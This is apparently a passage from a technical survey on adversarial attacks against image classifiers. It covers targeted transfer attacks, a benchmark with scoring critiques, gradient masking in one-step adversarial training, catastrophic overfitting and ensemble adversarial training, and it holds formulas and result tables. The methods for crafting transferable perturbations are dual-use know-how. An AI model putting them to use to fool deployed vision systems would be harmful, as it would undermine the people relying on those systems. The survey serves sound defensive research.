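A generator is a network that learns to produce perturbations, so the attacker does most of the computation in advance. TTP (transferable targeted perturbations) trains a generator against a surrogate classifier until the surrogate's outputs for perturbed images match its outputs for real images of the target class. The training matches both the overall distribution of outputs and the similarities between neighbouring images. TTP also randomly augments the training images to prevent overfitting.

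Each TTP generator handles one surrogate and one target class, so covering all 1,000 ImageNet classes for four surrogates would take 4,000 generators. C-GSP instead trains one generator for several classes, but in Zeng and colleagues' test on ten classes it averaged 47.3%, compared with 59.8% for TTP. CFM with Everywhere reached 75.5% without training a generator. Once trained, however, a generator produces each new perturbation with far less computation than an iterative attack.

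TTP also depends more on a large budget than the logit loss does. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate and DenseNet-121 as the victim, Zhao and colleagues measured 79.6% for TTP and 75.9% for the logit loss at a budget of 16. At a budget of 8, TTP fell to 37.5% and the logit loss to 44.5%. They attribute this to TTP's heavy reliance on recognisable patterns of the target class, which are hard to produce with a small budget.

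M3D (minimizing maximum model discrepancy) trains its generator against two classifiers, called discriminators. It is based on a theoretical result that how well an attack transfers depends on its success on the known models and on how much models can disagree about the altered images. The generator therefore learns to alter images so that both classifiers give the target label and disagree less, which makes it harder for the generator to exploit a quirk of either classifier.

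### The 2026 benchmark

Wang and colleagues ran targeted attacks for 300 steps with a perturbation budget of 16, normally using ResNet-50 as the surrogate. The table gives success rates in percent, and the last column gives the average over all 13 models, including ResNet-50.

| Attack | ResNet-50 | Seven other undefended models | Adversarially trained model | All 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Po+Trip | 100.0 | 6.4 | 0.1 | 11.6 |
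| Margin loss | 56.5 | 14.4 | 0.1 | 14.5 |
| Logit loss | 57.2 | 14.6 | 0.1 | 14.8 |
| TTP | 71.1 | 36.6 | 0.2 | 29.9 |
| CFM | 99.1 | 47.6 | 0.2 | 37.7 |
| OPS | 84.4 | 23.7 | 45.2 | 37.7 |
| Everywhere | 99.8 | 54.0 | 0.2 | 41.3 |
| M3D | 88.5 | 61.9 | 0.2 | 46.8 |
| L2T | 100.0 | 77.6 | 0.2 | 56.6 |

In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, L2T beat Everywhere on every undefended victim, for instance by 41.5% to 23.0% on the vision transformer (ViT), although their text ranks Everywhere first among the input transformations. L2T was designed for untargeted attacks. The five transformations designed for untargeted attacks average 31.9% and the four designed for targeted attacks 20.7%, yet Wang and colleagues write that the targeted designs generally outperform the others.

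They also conclude that attacks on a network's intermediate features consistently beat attacks on its logits. CFM's results support this, but FFT, which fine-tunes the image in feature space, averaged 13.3%, slightly less than the logit loss.

The logit loss did much worse here than in its original tests. From ResNet-50 to VGG-16, it succeeded 22.8% of the time, compared with 62.7% in Zhao and colleagues' experiments, and it succeeded only 57.2% of the time on the surrogate itself. This may be partly because the benchmark normally adds new losses to plain MI-FGSM, without the random resizing that Zhao and colleagues found so important. Different ResNet-50 weights could also contribute. The 14.8% average is therefore a poor guide to how well the logit loss can work with other methods.

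Using several surrogates did not make a plain targeted attack work on transformers either. The benchmark's basic ensemble attack produced the target label at least 98.9% of the time on three convolutional networks but less than 1% of the time on each of the four transformers. SASD-WS, which first trains its source model to have a flatter loss, had an average targeted success rate of 42.2% over all 13 models.

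Almost every method failed completely against the adversarially trained model. OPS seems to be an exception, with a success rate of 45.2%. It also reached 36.3%, 48.8% and 39.1% on three other defences, where most attacks scored close to zero. Yet it reached only 19.7% on VGG-16, which is undefended and much easier to attack.

A difference in scoring could explain this pattern. Wang and colleagues' formula for the success rate counts any wrong label as a success, which is correct only for untargeted attacks. They cannot have used it for most of the targeted results, because even weak untargeted attacks score about 40% on the adversarially trained model by that measure. If they used it for OPS on the defended models, a figure of 45.2% would be unsurprising. However, OPS had the highest untargeted success in the benchmark, so it might be a real exception, and the published results do not show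 which explanation is right. If OPS scored zero on those four defences, its average would fall from 37.7% to about 25%.

### Adding a second object

Later in 2026, Jiang, McDonagh and colleagues gave up the perturbation budget in *Let the Carrier Carry the Attack*. Their attack uses an image-generating model to add a second, less prominent object, called a carrier, to a picture. It then uses the classifier's gradient to guide changes to the whole image, to try to produce the target label while keeping the main subject recognisable.

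The carrier protects the subject because the attack scales the whole gradient to a fixed size. If the gradient has a length of 3 in the subject's region and 4 in the rest of the picture, its total length is 5 and the subject receives 3/5 of the update's length. Adding a carrier with a gradient of length 12 raises the total to 13, and the subject's fraction falls to 3/13. This calculation assumes that the carrier doesn't change the other gradients.

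Carriers also improved transfer, and the gain grew as they came to resemble the target class. Jiang and colleagues support this with a lower bound on the probability P that a victim outputs the target label:

$$P \ge 1 - \frac{2\bar{\kappa}}{\gamma^2}$$

γ is the margin by which an imaginary ideal classifier prefers the target class to any other, and κ̄ limits how much real classifiers differ from the ideal one on average. For κ̄ = 0.02, a margin of 0.4 guarantees 75% success, while a margin of 0.2 gives no guarantee. The analysis assumes, without proof, that a carrier closer to the target class never reduces the margin.

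The bound applies only when the margin is positive, meaning the ideal classifier would assign the target label, so the label is arguably correct for that image. The same problem affects the strongest kind of carrier, an object of the target class. If a classifier labels a picture of a dog and a teapot "teapot", the label matches an object in the picture, even if people consider the dog the main subject.

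## How one-step adversarial training hides the gradient

The attacks described so far take the model as given. Adversarial training changes the model, by training it on adversarial examples along with ordinary images or in place of them. Mądry and colleagues wrote its goal as a minimum over models of a maximum over perturbations:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\|\eta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} J_\theta(x + \eta,\, y) \right]$$

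Here θ denotes the model's weights, and the average is over the training images. The inner maximization finds the perturbation within the budget that gives the highest loss, and the outer minimization is ordinary training on the perturbed images. If the maximum loss on an image is close to zero, no perturbation within the budget can fool the model on that image.

Training repeatedly runs an attack against the current weights and adjusts them to lower the loss on the resulting images. Danskin's theorem supports this by showing that, for smooth functions, a small weight change that lowers the loss at the worst perturbation also lowers the worst-case loss. Neural networks do not quite meet the theorem's conditions. More importantly, the theorem concerns the worst perturbation, and a weak attack may produce one far from the worst.

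### One step for the inner maximum

An attack with N steps needs N extra gradients per image on each pass through the training data, which makes training roughly N times slower. When Kurakin and colleagues brought adversarial training to ImageNet in 2016, they needed 50 machines even with a one-step attack. They also tried training on iterative examples, but this took a lot of computation, made the model no more robust and lowered its accuracy on ordinary images. They suspected that only much larger models could benefit.

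They therefore generated adversarial images with a single gradient step towards the class the network gave the lowest probability. In each batch of 32 images, they replaced 16 with adversarial versions and gave these 0.3 times the weight of ordinary images in the loss. They drew a new maximum perturbation size between 0 and 16 for each image, because networks trained with a fixed maximum resisted only perturbations of exactly that size.

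One-step adversarial training worked very well against one-step attacks. With a budget of 16, Inception v3's accuracy on altered images rose from 29.5% to 73.9%, while its accuracy on ordinary images fell by 0.8 points. But the trained model was right only 1.5% of the time against an attack that took 20 steps towards the least likely class, hardly better than the undefended model's 0.7%. Kurakin and colleagues still expected the trained model to resist transferred attacks, because iterative attacks transferred poorly.

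### A weak attack instead of a robust model

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, found a flaw in that reasoning. With a one-step attack, training no longer minimises the worst-case loss but the loss on whatever the attack produces:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ J_\theta\big(x + \varepsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x J_\theta(x, y)),\; y\big) \right]$$

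The weights θ appear twice in this formula. They determine how well the model classifies the altered image, and they also determine the gradient that the attack follows. Training can therefore reach a low loss in two ways. The model can become robust, so that the loss is low everywhere within the budget. Or its gradient can become misleading, so that the attack finds a harmless perturbation while harmful ones remain:

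$$J_\theta(x^*_{\text{FGSM}},\, y) \;\ll\; \max_{\|\eta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} J_\theta(x + \eta,\, y)$$

Tramèr and colleagues call this second solution a degenerate minimum and compare it to reward hacking, in which a system scores well on its objective without doing what its designer wanted. The training loss does not distinguish the two solutions. The degenerate one may also be easier to reach, since Mądry and colleagues found that robust classification requires much larger networks than ordinary classification.

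An invented loss along a single colour value shows how the attack fails. The budget is 16, and the loss changes in straight lines between these points:

| Change in the colour value | −16 | −2 | 0 | +2 | +16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 5.00 |

At the original image, the loss rises slightly towards lower values, so FGSM lowers the value by 16 and ends with a loss of 0.10, which is less than the starting loss. The loss peaks at 5.00 at the opposite end of the range. Two steps of 8 do little better, because the first moves to −8, where the loss rises towards higher values, and the second returns to the original image.

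### The evidence from Inception v3

Tramèr and colleagues examined the adversarially trained Inception v3 from the 2016 study. For 1,000 images, they divided the loss under the one-step attack by the loss under an iterative attack, which they used as an estimate of the unknown maximum loss. The ratio averaged 19% for an undefended Inception v3 and 7% for the adversarially trained one. For Inception-ResNet v2, adversarial training lowered it from 17% to 8%. If training had made the models robust, the loss would have been low under both attacks and the ratio closer to 1.

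The cosine similarity between one-step and multi-step perturbations also fell from 0.13 to 0.02, so the two were almost at right angles on the trained model. A flat loss around the image could not explain this, because the average length of the gradient rose from 0.10 to 0.17.

This is a case of gradient masking, in which a model's gradient no longer points towards the perturbations that fool it. Wiyatno and colleagues define the term as a defence mechanism, and list forms in which the gradient is hard to compute, random, vanishing or exploding. By contrast, the gradient of the trained Inception v3 is exact, repeatable and of ordinary size, and nobody designed the masking as a defence.

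The table gives error rates in percent for four of the models that Tramèr and colleagues tested. All the attacks target the least likely class with a budget of 16, and any wrong label counts as an error.

| Attack | Inception v3 | Inception v3, adversarially trained | Inception-ResNet v2 | Inception-ResNet v2, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0 | 22.0 | 19.6 | 19.8 |
| One step on the model itself | 69.6 | 26.6 | 50.7 | 21.4 |
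| One step, transferred from Inception v4 | 43.8 | 36.3 | 38.0 | 31.0 |
| Random step, then one step on the model itself | 80.0 | 64.8 | 56.3 | 37.5 |
| Two steps on the model itself | 86.3 | 58.3 | 69.9 | 41.6 |

White-box access normally helps an attacker, as it does against both undefended models, but it made attacks on the adversarially trained Inception v3 weaker. One-step examples computed from that model's own gradient raised its error rate by less than 5 points above the rate for ordinary images, while examples from three undefended models raised it by 13 to 14 points, to about 36%. Harmful perturbations still existed, but another model's gradient was more useful for finding them.

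The trained model's one-step examples also became weaker against other models. Inception v4 mislabelled 31.1% of the images altered with the trained Inception v3's gradient, compared with 39.2% for the undefended version. This suggests that the trained model had not simply memorised what its own one-step examples look like, because those examples should then still fool other models. Examples made with a robust model can also transfer poorly to undefended models, so this result would prove little by itself, but the iterative attacks had already shown that the trained model was not robust.

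### A random step first

If the misleading slopes occur only close to the image, an attacker can move away before measuring them. Tramèr and colleagues' R+FGSM takes a random step of size α and then uses the rest of the budget for a gradient step:

$$x' = x + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}(\mathcal{N}(0, I)), \qquad x^* = x' + (\varepsilon - \alpha) \cdot \operatorname{sign}(\nabla_{x'} J(x', y))$$

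The first part raises or lowers each colour value by α at random. In the one-dimensional example, with α = 8, a random step upwards lands where the loss is rising steeply, and the gradient step then reaches the peak. After a random step downwards, the gradient step returns to the original image. The attack therefore finds a loss of 5.00 half the time, although it, like FGSM, computes only one gradient.

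Adding a random step before the least-likely-class step raised the adversarially trained Inception v3's error rate from 26.6% to 64.8%. Two gradient steps raised it only to 58.3%, so near the image, this model's gradient was a worse guide than a random direction. On the undefended Inception v3, two gradient steps worked better. The random step also makes the attack transfer less well between models, which limits its use against an unknown model.

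Training on R+FGSM examples does not solve the problem. Tramèr and colleagues trained a small MNIST network on them, and it classified more than 90% of R+FGSM examples correctly but only 18.0% of 20-step PGD examples. They instead used examples computed on other, fixed models, whose gradients the training cannot distort.

### Random starts that work, until they don't

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, found that one-step training could succeed after all if the attack started from a random point anywhere within the budget, as PGD does. They took a single gradient step of size α from that point and clipped the result. The table gives the accuracy of their CIFAR-10 models against 50-step PGD with ten restarts and a budget of 8.

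| Starting point in training | Step size | Accuracy against PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original image | 8 | 0.0 |
| Perturbation from the previous batch | 8 | 42.4 |
| Random | 8 | 44.0 |
| Random | 10 | 46.1 |
| Random | 16 | 0.0 |

Seven-step PGD training reached 50.7% but took 69 minutes instead of 12. A step of 16 fails because it moves every colour value to the limit of the budget regardless of where it started, so the training examples again lie only at the extremes. R+FGSM has a related weakness. With α at half the budget, its two steps either add up or cancel, so a colour value changes by the full budget or not at all. On MNIST, R+FGSM training gave an average robust accuracy of 34.6% over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 36 points. The new version gave 86.2%, with a standard deviation of less than one point.

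In these failures, a model would become moderately robust and then suddenly lose all its accuracy against PGD within a few passes through the training data. Wong and colleagues named this "catastrophic overfitting". They kept some of the robustness by checking a small batch with PGD during training and stopping before the collapse, which gave 38.9% accuracy against PGD when the training attack started from the original image.

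Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, followed one collapse on CIFAR-10 closely. Accuracy against PGD fell from 40.1% to zero, while accuracy against FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. They also tracked what they call gradient alignment, the average cosine between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point r within the budget:

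$$\mathbb{E}\left[ \cos\big( \nabla_x J(x, y),\; \nabla_x J(x + r,\, y) \big) \right], \qquad r \sim \mathcal{U}(-\varepsilon, \varepsilon)$$

The alignment is 1 if the loss is linear within the budget, which is exactly when FGSM finds the worst perturbation. The alignment dropped from 0.95 to 0.05 in a single pass through the data, and FGSM and PGD perturbations became less similar at the same time. The collapsed model thus looks like the degenerate minimum described by Tramèr and colleagues, which training can evidently reach after a long period of real progress.

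A network does not have to be deep to collapse in this way. One with a single convolutional layer and four filters did so after one filter had turned into an edge detector that strongly amplifies fine noise. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion set that filter to zero, alignment recovered from 0.08 to 0.71. They could not find any such filter in deep networks.

### Why a random start helps

Wong and colleagues thought that random starts help by making the training examples more varied. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by moving every PGD training perturbation to a corner of the permitted range, where each value changes by exactly plus or minus ε. Robust accuracy was 50.6%, compared with 50.5% for normal PGD training, so training only on corner perturbations is not enough to cause collapse.

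Their own explanation is that random starts followed by clipping make the perturbation shorter, and the linear approximation behind FGSM is better over short distances. The mean squared change per colour value is

$$-\frac{\alpha^3}{6\varepsilon} + \frac{\alpha^2}{2} + \frac{\varepsilon^2}{3}$$

With a budget of 8 and a step of 10, this is 50.5, equivalent to a change of about 7.1. Plain FGSM training with a step of 7 and no randomness should then work equally well, and it reached 45.4%, against 45.6% with random starts. Both experiments stopped training early if the model began to collapse. Without early stopping, random starts only raised the largest usable budget from 6 to 9, and robust accuracy was zero at a budget of 10.

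Perturbation length cannot be the whole explanation either. In *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2021) kept the random start but left out the clipping. Removing the clipping can only make perturbations longer. With a budget of 8 and a step of 10, the typical change would rise from 7.1 to 11. Yet their models reached 47.6% accuracy against PGD, compared with 43.6% with clipping, and trained without collapse up to a budget of 11.

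### The shape of a collapsed model

In the invented example, FGSM fails because the slope points the wrong way. In collapsed CIFAR-10 models, the full step also goes too far. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli found that a new decision boundary appears between the image and the FGSM example, so a small step in the FGSM direction fools the model more often than a full one. *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* (2022) likewise reports that the loss is highest in the middle of the permitted range.

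Kim, Lee and Lee (2021), in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Single-step Adversarial Training*, trace this to training only on perturbations of maximum size, which leaves the loss at intermediate distances uncontrolled. Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, call it "epsilon overfitting". Their collapsed model, trained with a budget of 8, did well against FGSM steps of 6 but badly against steps of 2. Kurakin and colleagues drew their budgets at random to avoid the same symptom, but their model's gradient still became misleading, so varying the size is not enough to prevent this.

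The problem also occurs with attacks other than FGSM. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli trained models on one step of DeepFool, an attack that estimates the distance to the nearest decision boundary. Those models also collapsed, but without a new boundary appearing along the perturbation. Instead, the attack began to produce perturbations too short to be useful. This supports Tramèr and colleagues' general argument, because in each case training weakened the attack in whatever way that attack allowed.

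### Recent explanations and repairs

By 2026, researchers could detect a collapse before accuracy fell. Teymourian and colleagues compare the gradient used to make a training example with the gradient at the resulting example. Training already does nearly all the work of computing the second gradient, so the check adds almost no computation. In one run, the similarity between the two gradients began to fall at batch 3,775, about 50 batches before the accuracies against FGSM and PGD visibly separated.

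Their training method, SORA, also uses the two gradients to choose the step size. If v is the fraction of the original slope that remains at the altered image, the next maximum step is

$$\alpha^* = \min\left( \alpha_{\max},\; \frac{\alpha_0}{1 - v} \right)$$

The step limit is where the loss would peak if it were a parabola whose slope falls to a fraction v of its starting value over a distance α₀. The limit is 10α₀ when v = 0.9 and 2α₀ when v = 0.5, so steps shorten as the loss becomes more curved. SORA draws a random step between zero and this limit for each colour value. It prevented collapse across several datasets and architectures with one set of settings.

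Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, studied the weights instead of the loss around each image, saving a model every 100 batches during plain FGSM training on CIFAR-10. Between two consecutive saves, accuracy against ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on ordinary images rose from 73% to 80%. A running average of the weights kept 44% to 46% robust accuracy throughout. Moving in a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones changed the training loss by at most 7.5% but removed about 70% to 77% of the robustness. Pan concludes that the weights drift into the collapsed state rather than being driven there, because the training loss is nearly flat in that direction.

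This differs from the account of Tramèr and colleagues, in which the model learns to weaken the attack because doing so lowers the training loss. The 7.5% figure may understate that effect. Pan trained with strong label smoothing, which sets the target probability for the true label at only about 60%. The smoothed loss cannot fall below roughly 1.4, and random guessing gives 2.3, so a 7.5% change covers a fair part of the available range. Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw FGSM accuracy double, which also suggests that collapse considerably lowers the loss on the training attack.

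*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, a pattern in the training data that a model learns to treat as a trigger for a label. Like label leaking, this could explain the high accuracy on FGSM examples. It fits the ImageNet case less well, because training on examples that target the least likely class avoids label leaking, yet the gradient was still masked. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) found that collapsed models have lost almost all the features that several classes share, which describes the effect of the collapse more than its cause.

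To prevent collapse, Pan resets the weights to their running average whenever validation accuracy against PGD drops more than 8 points below its best. He combined this with a one-step method that also keeps the model's outputs for ordinary and altered images close together. On CIFAR-10, none of four runs collapsed with the reset, compared with two of four without it. The models trained with the reset averaged 50.5% accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. Multi-step training with averaged weights also reached 50.5%, but took about twice as much computation. Four successful runs are weak evidence of reliability, since Pan notes that they are consistent with a true collapse rate as high as 53%. The reset also fails to rescue plain FGSM training, in which the averaged weights eventually drift too.

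*Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) avoids collapse at a budget of 8 without random starts or any other noise, by changing the norm that shapes the one-step perturbation. This takes about 2% more computation than FGSM training.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from small images and a budget of 8. On ImageNet, Wong and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with random starts in 12 hours, and it classified 43.4% of images correctly under PGD with a budget of 2 and 30.2% with a budget of 4. At those budgets, Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw no collapse even without random starts. At a budget of 6, training with random starts collapsed after three passes through the data, but plain FGSM training did not, the reverse of what they had found on CIFAR-10. They lacked the resources to repeat the run. The usual budget for transferred attacks on ImageNet is 16, which is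 larger than any of these.

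## Ensemble adversarial training

One-step adversarial training goes wrong because the model can distort the gradient that the attack follows. To prevent this, Tramèr and colleagues computed most of the training examples on other models, whose weights stay fixed. Their method works like this:

1. Train a few ordinary classifiers and freeze their weights.
2. Draw a batch of 16 images.
3. Pick a source at random, either the model in training or one of the fixed models.
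4. For half of the images, find the class to which the source gives the lowest probability, and take one full step towards it with the source's gradient.
5. Replace those eight images with the altered versions, keeping their true labels.
6. Update the weights of the model in training, and return to step 2.

### Why the source should be fixed

For a source with weights φ, the altered version of an image x is

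$$a_\varphi(x) = x - \varepsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x J_\varphi(x, y_{LL}))$$

With K fixed models and each source equally likely, training minimises this average loss on altered images:

$$\frac{1}{K+1} \left[ \mathbb{E}\, J_\theta(a_\theta(x), y) + \sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbb{E}\, J_\theta(a_{\varphi_k}(x), y) \right]$$

As in ordinary one-step training, the model can lower its loss on adversarial examples made with its own gradient by making that gradient misleading. Training does not change the examples made with the fixed models, so the model can lower its loss on those only by classifying them better.

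In the earlier example of an invented loss, the misleading slope led the model's own one-step attack to a loss of 0.10, although the loss at the other end of the range was 5.00. Suppose the gradients of two fixed models point to that other end. The average loss over the three sources is then (0.10 + 5.00 + 5.00)/3, or 3.37, so training has to reduce the loss from the harmful perturbation.

Ensemble adversarial training removes an easy way for the new model to lower its training loss without becoming robust, but it does not guarantee robustness. For a given perturbation budget, each fixed model produces exactly one altered version of each image, so the new model could learn to resist those versions without resisting others nearby.

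### The three models and their names

Tramèr and colleagues trained three models this way on ImageNet. The names below are the ones that later papers use.

| Ensemble-trained model | Architecture | Fixed models that supplied examples |
|---|---|---|
| Inc-v3ens3 | Inception v3 | Inception v3, ResNet v2 with 50 layers |
| Inc-v3ens4 | Inception v3 | Inception v3, ResNet v2 with 50 layers, Inception-ResNet v2 |
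| IncRes-v2ens | Inception-ResNet v2 | Inception v3, Inception-ResNet v2 |

The number in a model's name includes the model being trained as one of the sources, so "ens3" means two fixed models plus the model itself. IncRes-v2ens also had three sources, although its name has no number. Kurakin's *Adversarially trained ImageNet models* offers the weights for download and describes the three models as trained on ensembles of three, four and three models. IncRes-v2ens is also available in timm, a widely used library of image models (Hugging Face, *Ensemble Adversarial Inception ResNet v2*). Because the weights are public, later studies could attack the same models.

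### A guarantee with a condition

Tramèr and colleagues support the method with a theorem from domain adaptation, the study of models used on data that differs from their training data. Informally, if a model resists the attacks from the fixed models, its error on a future transferred attack is also bounded, provided that attack is "not much stronger", on average, than the ones used in training.

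The formal version treats each attack as a source of data. Let R̂ be a model's average loss on N training examples from the K fixed models, and R its expected loss under a future attack A*. With probability at least 1 − δ, every model h of the chosen type satisfies

$$\left| \hat{R}(h) - R(h, A^*) \right| \le \operatorname{disc} + 2 R_N + O\!\left( \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{N}} \right)$$

R_N measures how flexible this type of model is, and it shrinks towards zero as N grows. The discrepancy, disc, compares the future attack with each training attack Aᵢ:

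$$\operatorname{disc} = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{i=1}^{K} \sup_{h_1, h_2} \left| P_{A_i}(h_1 = h_2) - P_{A^*}(h_1 = h_2) \right|$$

Here P(h₁ = h₂) is the share of altered images to which two models give the same label, and the supremum is the largest difference in that share between the two attacks, over all pairs of models. If two models agree on 90% of the images from every training attack but on only 40% of those from the future attack, the discrepancy is at least 0.5. If the loss counts errors, a model with a 10% error rate in training could then have a 60% error rate under the future attack without violating the bound.

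The bound may be nearly uninformative for large networks, because the supremum covers every pair of models that the architecture allows. A flexible architecture probably includes two models that agree on almost all images from one attack and disagree on most images from another. The discrepancy would then be close to 1, and any error rate would satisfy the bound. The proof also leaves out the ordinary images and the examples computed on the model itself. It applies to any future attack, including one that exceeds the perturbation budget, but the discrepancy for such an attack would probably be large.

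### The ImageNet test

To test the models against transferred attacks, Tramèr and colleagues used three surrogates that had supplied no training examples: Inception v4, a 50-layer ResNet v1 and a 101-layer ResNet v2. They ran five attacks on each surrogate and on all three together, for 20 attacks in total. The five were FGSM, I-FGSM, PGD, a single step towards the least likely class, and that same step preceded by a random step. They altered 10,000 random images with a budget of 16/256 on a scale from 0 to 1, almost exactly the usual 16 colour steps.

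The table gives error rates in percent. The last column shows each model's highest error rate across the 20 transferred attacks.

| Model | Ordinary images | One step on the model itself | Worst transferred attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, undefended | 22.0 | 69.6 | 51.2 |
| Inception v3, one-step training | 22.0 | 26.6 | 40.8 |
| Inc-v3ens3 | 23.6 | 30.0 | 34.0 |
| Inc-v3ens4 | 24.2 | 43.3 | 33.4 |
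| Inception-ResNet v2, undefended | 19.6 | 50.7 | 44.4 |
| Inception-ResNet v2, one-step training | 19.8 | 21.4 | 34.5 |
| IncRes-v2ens | 20.2 | 26.0 | 27.0 |

These models mislabel 20% to 24% of ordinary images, so much of the remaining error is not caused by the attacks. The worst transferred attack adds 29.2 points to the error of the undefended Inception v3, 18.8 points after one-step training, and about 10 points after ensemble adversarial training. It adds only 6.8 points to the error of IncRes-v2ens.

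The results changed little when Tramèr and colleagues used smaller budgets or other surrogates. They also attacked Inc-v3ens3 with examples computed on Inc-v3ens4, and these did not transfer well either.

However, the attacks in this test were fairly weak. FGSM was the most effective, since iterative attacks without momentum tend to overfit their surrogate. Attacking the three surrogates together worked no better than attacking them one at a time. In contrast, Dong and colleagues, who used momentum and averaged the surrogates' logits, gained a lot from attacking several surrogates together when the victim models were undefended.

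### Attackers with adversarially trained surrogates

The fixed models in training and the three surrogates in the test were all undefended. An attacker could use an adversarially trained surrogate instead, and the theorem gives little assurance about that case. In *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) tried this with a surrogate trained on multi-step adversarial examples. Their method also penalises differences between the logits for an ordinary image and its altered version. An iterative attack computed on that surrogate and aimed at a random class cut the accuracy of the ensemble-trained Inception v3 from 66.6% to 47.1%.

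The surrogate did not need to be robust for this to work. Kannan and colleagues reported 27.9% accuracy for it under white-box attack, but *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018) reduced that to 0.6% with a stronger attack.

*Defense That Attacks* (2025) found the same pattern across a large collection of models. Adversarial examples from adversarially trained surrogates transferred better than those from ordinary ones, and best of all to other adversarially trained models. The suggested cause is that adversarial training leads models to rely on more meaningful features, which different models share. The transfer results agree with what Djilani and colleagues found for robust victims.

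Even an undefended surrogate can produce unfamiliar attacks if it is only partly trained. In *Gray-box Adversarial Training*, Vivek, Mopuri and Babu (2018) trained a held-out model on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and saved a version after every pass through the data. They then computed FGSM examples on each saved version. The examples from early versions lowered the accuracy of ensemble-trained models by 15 to 20 points.

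The choice of training attacks also matters for deepfake detectors, which try to tell generated or manipulated images from real ones. According to *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (2026), training a detector on examples from several attacks and surrogates made it more resistant to transferred attacks, but the benefit depended heavily on how closely the training data matched the test data.

### What the extra robustness costs

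Ensemble adversarial training slightly lowers accuracy on ordinary images. It raises error by 1.6 to 2.2 percentage points for Inception v3 and by 0.6 for Inception-ResNet v2, while one-step adversarial training barely changes it.

The models also become easier to fool with a white-box one-step attack, because their training includes fewer altered images generated from the model itself. These make up a third of the altered images for Inc-v3ens3, whose error under this attack is 30.0%, and a quarter for Inc-v3ens4, whose error is 43.3%.

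Training also takes longer. Inception v3 needed 187 passes through the training images with one-step adversarial training, while the two ensemble-trained versions needed 280. Tramèr and colleagues attribute this to the harder examples and the smaller batches, which they had to cut from 32 images to 16 to fit all the models into memory. Inception-ResNet v2 needed only 175 passes, compared with about 160 for ordinary training.

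Each pass could in principle take less compute than in one-step training, because the fixed models' gradients for all the training images can be computed once and stored. With three fixed models, only one batch in four would then need an extra gradient calculation. Tramèr and colleagues did not do this in their experiments. The method also requires training the fixed models first, unless suitable ones are already available.

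### Decoupling or diversity

Ensemble adversarial training could work because it decouples many of the training examples from the model being trained, so that the model cannot weaken them, and because it makes the examples more diverse. Tramèr and colleagues mainly credit the decoupling. Switching from one-step training to training on examples from two fixed models and the model itself lowered Inception v3's worst transferred error by 6.8 points, while adding a third fixed model lowered it by only 0.6. Each error rate was measured on 10,000 images and has a sampling error of about 0.9 points either way, so the 0.6-point gain is uncertain.

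The comparison does not fully separate the two explanations, because Inc-v3ens3 was already trained with two different fixed models. An ImageNet model trained with a single fixed source would have separated them better. Tramèr and colleagues ran that test on MNIST, with four small networks called A to D. The table shows the worst error rate, in percent, over 12 transferred attacks with a budget of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.

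| Network | One-step training | One fixed model of the same type | Three fixed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10.8 | 6.6 | 6.5 |
| B | 8.9 | 6.8 | 8.8 |
| C | 29.3 | 17.2 | 14.5 |
| D | 32.5 | 38.6 | 29.8 |

The results for networks A and C support the decoupling explanation, because a single fixed model of the same type brings most of the improvement. The results for network D do not, because a single fixed model raised its worst error and increased its average error over the 12 attacks from 23.5% to 28.0%. Using three fixed models lowered the worst error and reduced the average to 15.6%. D consists only of fully connected layers, and its loss stays close to linear after one-step training. It therefore has little gradient masking for decoupling to remove, which may be why only diversity helped.

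Network B is unusual because it randomly drops some of its input pixels during training, a technique called input dropout. This has a similar effect to a randomised attack and reduces gradient masking without any fixed models. After one-step training, the loss under a one-step attack on B was 8% of the loss under a strong iterative attack, compared with 1% without input dropout. Input dropout slowed training and brought the other three networks only marginal benefits. Tramèr and colleagues left it out on ImageNet because earlier work had found that it considerably lowers accuracy there.

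### Less masking, but not none

To see whether masking had decreased on ImageNet, Tramèr and colleagues again compared the one-step loss with the iterative loss. For Inception v3, the ratio rises as the share of examples from the model itself falls:

| Inception v3 model | Share of altered images computed on the model itself | One-step loss as a share of iterative loss |
|---|---|---|
| One-step training | All | 7% |
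| Inc-v3ens3 | One third | 13% |
| Inc-v3ens4 | One quarter | 18% |
| Undefended | No altered images | 19% |

For Inception-ResNet v2, ensemble adversarial training raised the ratio from 8% to 14%. Two gradient steps also worked better against the ensemble-trained models than a random step followed by a gradient step, whereas the reverse was true for the one-step-trained Inception v3. The ensemble-trained models' gradients were useful for attacks again, which makes these models easier to analyse but not robust.

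Tramèr and colleagues also estimated how many independent directions around an image contain adversarial examples. They looked for perturbations at right angles to one another that each use the full budget and fool the model.

The search starts from the signs of the model's gradient and flips some of them in a fixed pattern. For four perturbations, the patterns are

$$(-,+,+,+), \quad (+,-,+,+), \quad (+,+,-,+), \quad (+,+,+,-)$$

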